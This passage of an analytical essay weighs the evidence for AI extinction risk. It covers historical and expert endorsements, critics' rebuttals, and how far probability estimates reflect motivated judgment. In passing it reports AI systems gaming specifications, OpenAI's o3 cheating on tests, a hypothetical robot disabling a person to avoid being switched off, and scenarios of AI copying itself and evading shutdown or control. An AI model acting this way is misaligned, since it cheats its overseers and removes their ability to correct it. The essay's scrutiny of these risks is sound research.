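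The damage in these cases was mostly wasted time. To argue from them to extinction, an advocate must also claim that the system is powerful enough to do enormous harm while pursuing the wrong thing, and that people either don't notice or can't stop it. The security tests of 2026, in which several companies' models broke into real outside systems, bear more directly on those claims than the boat and bicycle cases do. A more capable system can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, but developers can also use capable systems to search for those loopholes first. Which effect is larger depends on how much effort companies put into looking, and none of the experiments was designed to measure that.

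## Whether people outside the movement reached the conclusion independently

The engineers who ran into specification gaming mostly fixed it, and hardly any concluded that AI might kill everyone. Other people without obvious ties to transhumanism did reach that conclusion, or something close to it. Some wrote decades before the movement existed, and others are leading AI researchers who changed their minds in public. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they didn't get the idea from the movement.

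### What independence requires

A person reached the conclusion independently of the movement if all of the following are true:

- They formed the view before meeting the movement's writing, either directly or through somebody who had read it.
- They reasoned from premises of their own, such as results in their own field.
- The movement did not fund them, hire them or single them out because they agreed with it.

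Money is a real concern because, as The Point's *Dispatches from the present* notes, Sam Bankman-Fried was among the most generous funders of AI risk research. Selection can also happen without money. A campaign looking for eminent supporters will find those who agree, and the public may never hear about those who declined.

Suppose n people each estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of their average estimate is

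σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m completely independent people would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent people. A hundred such people are equivalent to 1.98, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2. One newcomer whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add a full 1 to the total, far more than another ninety of the same kind would. If the correlation were only 0.1, the original ten would be equivalent to more than five. Nobody has measured ρ for people who worry about AI, so the formula can't give the number of independent voices among them, but it shows why a long list of names may be weak evidence.

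### Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a half-joking letter to a Christchurch newspaper. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he asked what kind of creature would succeed humans in "the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were building it. He argued that people, by choosing which machines to keep and improve, did for machines what natural selection does for animals.

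Butler expected people to become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and probably to live better than before. He thought machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. He still called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and said that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved. In his account, people lose control because they can't do without machines, and no machine has to plan anything. Butler wrote two years before Galton's first article on inherited talent, so he did not get the idea from eugenics, although both men were applying Darwin.

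Osborne recounts in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Butler later worked the letter into his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The computing pioneer Alan Turing had read the novel. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities. He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, he said, as they do in *Erewhon*. He gave no reason why machines would pursue anything harmful and did not say what would become of people.

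Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came much closer to the modern argument. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener worried that machines work so fast that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that had learned from war games would be more dangerous, because if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's interests, "even that of national survival".

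Wiener's argument did not require a machine cleverer than people. He thought the brain would stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time. In his examples, people can still stop the machine but realise too late that they need to. He came closest to the idea of a machine resisting control when he compared it to a slave and argued that no servant can be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. Stephen Cave warns about this old link between intelligence and power, although Wiener used it to criticise the masters.

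I. J. Good, the statistician whose argument about machines designing better machines still supports forecasts of an intelligence explosion, was an optimist in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and mentions control only in a proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to an account quoted in the encyclopedia article *Existential risk from AI*, Good later suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

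| Writer | More capable machines? | Wrong goals? | Machines resist correction? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Yes, gradually | No, they have no wants | No, people depend on them | People live like domestic animals |
| Turing, 1951 | Yes, soon after machines start to think | Not discussed | Not discussed | Machines take control |
| Wiener, 1960 | Faster, but not cleverer in every way | Yes | Only suggested, by the comparison with slaves | Ruin, possibly of a whole country |
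| Good, 1965 | Yes, explosively | Only as a condition of safety | Not discussed | Survival, if the machine is docile |

None of the four set out all five steps of the AI risk argument, and none mainly expected extinction. They were also not independent of one another, since Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Good had worked as a statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team. People also remember these four because their worries now look prescient, but plenty of other clever people thought about machines and were not worried.

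All four were still independent of organised transhumanism, which began in the late 1980s. Instead, they influenced the movement. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, the essay that spread the idea of a coming break in human history, quoted Good at length. Wiener may have had less direct influence. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* expressed surprise at how strongly the paper overlapped with the forum's own discussions of AI risk, which would be odd if members had been working from the paper all along. Wiener is the best case of independent discovery, but his conclusion was that fast machines with badly specified goals are hard to correct, which doesn't depend on superintelligence.

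### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Independent discovery is much harder to claim for people who changed their minds recently. Lazar and colleagues pointed out that by May 2023, 10 Downing Street had invoked the extinction risk and a White House document on AI strategy had mentioned it. AI researchers who took up the warning after that had almost certainly heard it from somebody else.

Outsiders who learned the argument from the movement could still check it. A competent person's endorsement is evidence for an argument if that person would have been less likely to endorse a bad one. Suppose an expert accepts 80 per cent of sound arguments and 40 per cent of unsound ones. Acceptance then doubles the odds that the argument is sound. Rejection divides the odds by three, because the expert rejects 20 per cent of sound arguments and 60 per cent of unsound ones. One such expert on each side would leave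 the odds at two thirds of where they started. These percentages are invented, but any fair count has to include the people who checked the argument and rejected it.

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell has the strongest claim to having reached his premises independently. In 1999, he and two other researchers proved which bonuses can be added to a reward without changing the best behaviour, so he had dealt with badly chosen rewards before Yudkowsky's institute existed. He and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, by asking what would happen if AI succeeded, but they reached no firm conclusion. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a 2013 talk in which he ranked the arrival of superintelligent AI above a cure for ageing or a visit from aliens as the biggest event in humanity's future. He blames the danger on his own field's practice of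 defining its task as giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise, and he quotes Wiener on that danger.

But Russell knew of the movement's work by then. The 2009 edition of the textbook cites Yudkowsky on how to design a friendly AI. Open Philanthropy later gave about $5.5 million to the research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, but he was already worried before he received the money, so it doesn't explain why he became worried. His case is an endorsement of the movement's argument, with a good deal of independent support for the second step, that training does not reliably produce the intended goals.

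Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger of AI. He explained that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His own work on neural networks changed his mind. Thousands of copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them immediately by exchanging the numbers that store what they have learned, whereas people have to explain things to each other slowly. Existing models also seemed to hold far more knowledge than a brain does, with far fewer connections.

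Hinton was already worried about control in 2015, when a New Yorker profile of Bostrom quoted him as saying that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He did not expect AI more intelligent than people before 2070, so the worry had little urgency. His change of mind in 2023 is expert evidence about the first step of the argument, that people will build far more capable AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether such systems would have the wrong goals, because on that question he mostly repeats reasoning that AI risk advocates had published years before.

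Yoshua Bengio changed his mind in the same period and for a similar reason, after ChatGPT led him to expect AI to match people sooner. The argument wasn't new to him either. In a public Facebook exchange in 2019, he had asked Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and Hinton, to respond to Russell's case. His first long article on "rogue AI", in May 2023, cited Bostrom.

Gebru took that citation as a sign that Bengio had joined the TESCREAL bundle, but he opposes one of its central hopes. The notes on a magazine article in *Can Humanity Survive AI* record his reply to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who thinks intelligence could go on well without "meat humans". Bengio said that people with such aims were playing dice with humanity's future. He wanted to make it a crime to build AI that could overpower people and had self-interest designed into it. Bengio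 therefore gave his endorsement while rejecting the successor species that Torres accuses transhumanists of wanting.

Hinton and Bengio have worked in the same small field for decades and reacted to the same few products, so their endorsements of the existential risk argument are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. LeCun belongs to the same circle and disagrees with both of them.

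### Gowers and Tsimerman

The best record of how an outsider comes to take the warning seriously is a blog post by the British mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says that he had long worried more about climate change and had actively avoided the subject of AI because he was afraid it would force responsibilities on him. He asked whether, if he came to believe in a 30 per cent chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

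Gowers had even argued with Yudkowsky in person, in a three-hour conversation recorded in January 2025. It was never released, he thinks because he raised only elementary objections. His main one was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now compares such arguments to those of climate deniers who raise a point without looking up the standard reply. The standard reply may be wrong, but someone who rejects the argument for AI risk should have an answer to that reply.

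In the autumn of 2026, Jessica Wang, another mathematician who had turned to AI safety, gave him Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a conference dinner. He read it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. He doesn't claim to be original, and says it is hard to separate what he has read from what he has worked out himself. He also doesn't defend any particular probability, because he feels far too uncertain.

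Gowers is not independent by the definition above, and he says so clearly. But he had a motive to reject the argument, a habit of checking proofs and no career in AI to protect. After checking the argument, he concluded that people should take the risk seriously, but he did not endorse the book's forecast that everyone will die.

Gowers also came to the subject through another convert. He began to read about it after Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at Toronto, asked him to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported that he would join OpenAI. A year earlier, he and Andrew Critch, who used to work at MIRI, had written a paper classifying ways that AI might kill everyone. If the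 errors of Critch, Tsimerman and Gowers had a correlation of 0.8, their agreement would provide as much evidence as that of 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent people.

Tsimerman does have first-hand knowledge of one part of the argument, which is how fast AI is improving at mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicts that AI will be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. AI systems struggled with school competition problems as recently as 2025, but in May 2026 one of OpenAI's systems disproved a conjecture, and many mathematicians thought the work worthy of a top journal. He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears that the careers they would train for may not exist. Few people can judge that progress better. But seeing AI improve at mathematics gave Tsimerman no special insight into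 what goals an AI would have. On that question, he offers a hope that mathematicians can prove that systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways. He also told Gowers that one of his two reasons for leaving was that the research he enjoyed had little future.

### The essay in Qiushi

In November 2026 the warning appeared in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, which is far removed from the Extropians' mailing list. In an essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) wrote that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that people did not expect and might even threaten human survival.

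Qing Yuan gives no argument for this claim and cites nobody to support it. Later the essay calls for safety limits that nobody may cross and for keeping AI under human control at all times. Most of the rest concerns deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, the gap between rich and poor countries, and foreign export controls. The danger of extinction supports the essay's wider case that no country can manage AI alone and that other countries should stop forming exclusive clubs, so Qing Yuan may have included it partly because it serves China's interests.

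The Party had many chances to hear the warning from abroad. Dong's *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) describes scientists and policymakers from China and elsewhere nodding gravely in Shanghai in July 2025 as Hinton told them that AI might threaten human survival. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview about the open letter to prohibit superintelligence with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who argued for putting safety first. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that extinction warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China. The essay's phrase for an intelligence explosion also appears to be Good's, although some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

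jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan's opinion that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. The same post cautions that this may be the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. The essay is good evidence that people can hold the warning without transhumanist or longtermist values, since the hopes in it are for shared prosperity and national development. As evidence that the warning is true it adds very little, because readers can't tell whether anybody checked it.

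### Experts who examined the argument and rejected it

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. They said that people want power and survival because evolution gave their ancestors those drives, and that AI systems, which did not evolve in that way, would have those drives only if somebody put them in.

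In the 2019 Facebook exchange, Russell answered with the example of a robot that cares only about fetching coffee. Suppose fetching it is worth 1, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way. The robot's expected value is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables the person first, so it disables the person, even though it has no drive to survive or dominate. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out a term that penalises harm. In this example, any penalty above 0.01 would change the robot's choice.

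LeCun is right about the example, and Russell is right that a survival instinct isn't necessary. They still disagree about whether designers can think of every harmful shortcut, or at least correct the ones they miss. LeCun expects people to adjust machines' objectives as they have adjusted laws for people. The bicycle and boat experiments suggest that designers will miss some shortcuts but can fix them when the system is weak. So the dispute is about the fourth step, whether correction comes in time, and LeCun's long experience of building AI systems is relevant to it.

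In a 2019 New York Times article about Russell's book, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that anyone could build a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity yet so lacking in common sense that it pursued a goal in a way nobody wanted. She argues that goals, values and general intelligence are closely connected in people, and that there is no reason to expect a machine to have one without the others. Her argument challenges the idea that engineers can increase a machine's intelligence without changing its goals. Later evidence counts partly against her, because OpenAI's o3 cheated even though it could tell testers that this was not what the user wanted. However, o3 was far less capable than the kind of machine she was writing about.

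Soon after the 2023 extinction statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers responded with an argument from biology. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* rejects the common claim that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. About 370 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants. The paper argues that one species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that AI does none of these on its own. People supply its electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would presumably see that it needed people and try to keep them alive.

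Butler gave the same reason for optimism in 1863, and saw that it holds only until machines can reproduce without help. Richards and colleagues accept this too. If mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories were all automated, they write, a superintelligence might decide that people were a drain on resources. They think such automation is a long way off, because robots improve more slowly than software, and that people would have a chance to intervene at each stage. They dispute how likely extinction by a rogue AI is, and how high a priority it should be, more than the reasoning behind the concern. They call it very unlikely but possible, and support some research on it but object to making it a global priority.

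Their defence also conflicts with LeCun's. A machine would protect humanity for its electricity only if it were trying to keep running, and LeCun says nobody has reason to expect that. At most one of these arguments can be the reason AI is safe, so a reader can't count both.

Outside computer science, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, together with Simon Friederich, has argued that AI is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one, because people choose which systems to keep. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry's short answer is "nothing much". A group of biologists and AI scholars disputed this in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, warning that "Evolvable AI" could escape such control. The biologists brought premises from their own science, but they were joining an existing argument. Another philosopher, Michael Huemer, wrote *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* after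 readers urged him to take the risk more seriously. He starts with the field's history of exaggerated promises, such as the 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost forty, which is a reason to doubt predictions of when AI will reach a given ability, but not to doubt that it eventually will.

Some critics reject the argument without checking it. *AI Risks* (2023), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, calls the focus on extinction a "misguided bet" and dwells on Bankman-Fried, longtermism and Elon Musk's reported wish for clever people to have more children. Such rejections are about the believers, so they are no stronger as evidence than endorsements by people who merely trust those believers.

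The dissenters are no more independent of the movement than the converts, since they had all read or heard its claims before answering them. LeCun worked for Meta and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so both had employers with an interest in reassuring the public. But Agüera y Arcas's three co-authors on the *Illusion* essay belong to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and they publicly disagreed with him. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have much the same training and have seen much the same results, yet they still disagree, so neither side can claim that experts have settled the question. They differ mainly over how soon they expect such machines and whether they trust people to correct them in time.

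## How far the probability estimates are open to motivated judgment

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio disagree about whether people would correct a dangerous AI in time, and such disagreements become very large when people put numbers on them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, from 0 per cent (LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Hinton) to almost 100 per cent (Yudkowsky). When estimates can vary this much, people can settle on one that suits their interests, identity or hopes, often without noticing. AI risk advocates and their critics suspect each other of this kind of motivated judgment.

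### Why the number is a judgment

Every estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is a personal judgment, as Loi and colleagues objected. There are no past cases to count, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating the probability. Each estimate combines one person's views about how fast AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope.

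People can't improve estimates of extinction risk by scoring them against outcomes, as weather forecasters do with theirs. One common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10 per cent chance scores 0.01, and one who said zero scores 0. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to calculate the scores. A forecaster who cared only about their score would therefore say zero, whatever they believed.

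Human survival to 2100 would do little to show which forecasts were better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 3 per cent chance of extinction by then and another gives 0.38 per cent. Their probabilities of survival are 97 and 99.62 per cent, so if people were still alive in 2100, a reader who had thought the two equally credible should favour the second by odds of only about 1.03 to 1.

### Carlsmith's six steps

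The best-known attempt to build an estimate from its parts is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The last two columns below change the first five probabilities by a fifth. The sixth is unchanged because raising it by a fifth would take it above 100 per cent.

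| Step | Carlsmith | A fifth higher | A fifth lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand power | 65% | 78% | 52% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive versions that would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 48% | 32% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 78% | 52% |
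| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 48% | 32% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 12.8% | 1.7% |

Carlsmith gave the fifth step only 40 per cent, partly because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the defeat of all humanity. That is a sensible reason not to say 95 per cent, but it can't show that 40 is a better answer than 32 or 48. Those figures are a fifth lower and higher, which is a small difference of opinion. Yet someone who leans that far towards alarm at every step ends up with a final probability more than seven times as high as someone who leans that far towards calm.

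The bias has this effect only if it goes the same way each time. Suppose a separate coin toss decided whether each of the first five figures went up or down by a fifth. About five times in eight, the result would be 3.8 or 5.7 per cent, close to where Carlsmith started, because the errors would mostly cancel. All five would move in the same direction only one time in 16. Careless errors would vary in direction like the coin tosses, but a wish for a particular answer would shift every estimate the same way.

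Carlsmith is unusually open about how unstable his figure is. When he tried low and high values for the steps, he got answers from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood and whatever considerations were on his mind. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent, but he had not changed the figures for the six steps. Raising each of the first five by a seventh would roughly double the result.

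Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can also bias an estimate downwards. People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, and they may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, so each added step tends to lower the answer. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps. Carlsmith therefore treats his product as a lower bound for this kind of disaster. He also tried a version with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gives about 5 per cent. But he deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement isn't independent support for the estimate.

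*The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk into four probabilities and works backwards, choosing values that fit the totals well-known people have already announced. It openly presents these values as rough guesses, but anyone can easily do the same thing privately, by starting with the total that feels right and adjusting the steps until they produce it. Dividing an estimate into steps shows readers where they disagree with its author, but it protects against motivated judgment only if the author settles on the steps first and accepts the resulting total.

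### Forecasters who argued and stayed apart

A long, well-organised debate should bring people closer together if they disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes one such debate, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on possible causes of extinction and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions. The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the organisers rewarded them both for their own accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

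The debate hardly changed the forecasters' estimates. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert finished with a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38 per cent. The difference is a factor of about eight, close to that between the last two columns of the table. The forecasters may not have reasoned in Carlsmith's steps, but two groups can evidently differ this much without either making an unreasonable judgment at any point.

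Each group's background could have misled it. Many experts had chosen to spend their careers on disasters. Superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions about the next few months or years, where expecting little change is usually right. That expectation may have made their AI forecasts less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

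*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, studied 22 people from the two extremes. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was an independent evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them, and neither group moved far towards the other during the study.

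The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they cover far more than extinction. But the sceptics clearly didn't think AI was harmless, and mostly doubted that the worst would happen this century.

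Motivated judgment would produce a disagreement that survives this much discussion, but so would honest differences in people's starting views about how often the world changes drastically. A sceptic who thinks that dramatic predictions nearly always fail will want much stronger evidence before accepting one, and perhaps nothing likely to happen by 2030 would be strong enough.

More recent results show that the same kinds of people do respond to evidence about AI itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between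 them. This change can't come from who joined the panel, since it includes only people who answered both times.

The panel also predicted when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. If it happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. A belief that advanced AI is far away therefore doesn't easily explain superforecasters' low estimates of the danger, though those estimates came from a different panel answering different questions, and the update gives no new figure for extinction. The pattern fits the mixed position, on which people should come to agree about what AI systems can do but still disagree widely about the odds of disaster.

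### What surveys of AI researchers measure

The figure that journalists and advocates quote most often, a 5 per cent chance of extinction, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Different respondents received different wordings of the question.

| The researchers estimated the probability of | Median | Mean |
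|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a 2023 survey that asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. No researcher contradicted themselves, because each saw only one of the question's three wordings. But the groups were random, so the higher answer probably came from the wording, which may have made the outcome easier to picture. In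 the same survey, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the similar question about every occupation, the date was 2116.

Grace and colleagues cite an even larger effect from another study. College graduates who saw examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in a different format. These effects don't require a motive, but if a change of wording can move an estimate so easily, a person's hopes or loyalties probably can too.

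Only 15 per cent of the researchers the survey reached took part, and those who worry about AI might have been more willing to answer. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely in the invitation and offering participants $50. They looked for signs of bias in who responded and found none that would change the results much.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a less careful sample, the audience at an event about AI risk at Harvard. Before the event began, the median answer was already in the 40 to 60 per cent range. The study attributes much of the difference from the researchers' 5 per cent to who chose to attend, but it also notes that its question was worded differently and that AI had advanced for another two years.

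People may also choose to work in AI safety because they already think the risk is high. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, one researcher in ten put the chance of outcomes about as bad as extinction at 25 per cent or more. If AI safety recruited only from that tenth, everyone in the field would give an estimate that high, even if the work never changed anyone's mind. High estimates among safety researchers are therefore poor evidence of either bias or danger.

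### Motives on both sides

Critics can easily find motives for believing in the danger, and there are also motives for dismissing it, but evidence that any of these motives has changed an estimate is much harder to find. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, an overview of speculation about AI, connects research on existential risk with the technology industry's money and ambitions. People who work in AI safety get salaries and grants because others believe that the danger is real. They may also gain status from having seen it early, and many of their friends share the belief. The motives for dismissing the danger are just as ordinary. People don't want to believe that their children may be killed, and companies and their staff earn money from AI and want to sell shares.

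*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and compared their answers by job. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the figures below are average ratings.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
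| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers responded to the first two statements very differently from everyone else. But people who think the risks are real are more likely to go into safety research, so the gap would exist even if salaries had no effect. None of these surveys recorded people's estimates before and after they took such a job or lost a grant, so their results can't separate this self-selection from the influence of jobs and funding. The sample also included at most about ten safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship that Field was affiliated with.

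Carlsmith's estimate doubled within about a year. A steady interest in the subject can't easily explain such a sudden change, but it could have affected his initial estimate. He writes that the people he talks to most about AI risks are "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them", and that he tried to allow for this but found it difficult.

Field found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Within each camp, people's answers to separate factual questions tended to correlate with each other and with what they wanted. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. They may have believed what suited their wishes, but someone who thinks an off switch will work also has good reason to be less afraid of building AGI.

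The less concerned people were also less familiar with safety research. About 63 per cent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", safety researchers' term for the idea behind the argument's third step, or knew only the name. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That may help, but worried people are also more likely to read about the danger, so the correlation doesn't show that ignorance causes doubt. Similarly, people who know the vocabulary of homeopathy probably believe in it more often than people who don't.

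If income from AI made people complacent, industry staff should be less worried than academics. Industry respondents were slightly more likely to say that people overstate the risks, but slightly less likely to trust the off switch or to call safety work a waste of time. There were fewer than 20 of them, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Engineers may also be a poor test of the motive, because executives and investors have much more money at stake.

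In September 2026, Benthall remarked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that warnings of extinction were back in the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. A month later, Wallens asked in *Red Lines* why companies that believe extinction is imminent don't shut their systems down. That is a fair question about their sincerity. The usual reply is that a less careful rival would carry on, which is convenient for whoever gives it.

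But a commercial motive could push a company's statements either way. Warnings may advertise how powerful a product is, while reassurance may calm nervous investors. If a critic would call either one a sales pitch, nothing a company says could count against the critic's theory. Some of the warnings that Wallens discusses came from former employees, whose interests differ from the company's.

Gowers admitted that he had avoided the subject because he feared what it would demand of him. His account is believable because it doesn't flatter him, but it is only one person's report, and none of the surveys measured how many others avoid the subject for the same reason.

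The largest comparison between people with a stake in AI and people without one comes from Anthropic. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff mostly the same questions in August 2026. Ninety-one per cent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by then.

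The staff have an obvious motive to believe in rapid progress, because their employer's value depends on it. But they also use the technology far more than the public does, and Sacher and colleagues found signs that this affects their expectations. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of staff but only 26 per cent of the public said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. When the researchers entered everyone's answers into an economic model, the median staff member's answers implied American growth of 17.1 per cent in 2030, compared with 5.4 per cent for the median adult. Beliefs about time saved contributed more to this difference than anything else. Researchers could check those beliefs by timing tasks, so they are a much better subject for argument than the staff's motives.

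In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the connection was about equally strong. Staff apparently weren't protecting their employer by denying that its product could put people out of work. The survey covers progress and the economy, so it bears on the argument's first step and not on whether AI would escape control.

### What a stranger can check

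Race science also relied heavily on judgment, but the judgment was harder to see. Readers of Pearson's study of immigrant children could see its correlations more easily than the doubtful assumptions behind them. Carlsmith does not present his 40 per cent as a measurement. Estimates like his become misleading when people quote them without saying where they came from. For example, "AI researchers put the risk at 5 per cent" omits that another wording of the question produced 10 per cent.

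Statistical results don't depend on trust in this way, which is why both sides in the dispute over sterilisation could use the same calculation. A stranger can check Carlsmith's multiplication just as easily, but has no way to find out whether a starting figure such as 40 per cent is right.

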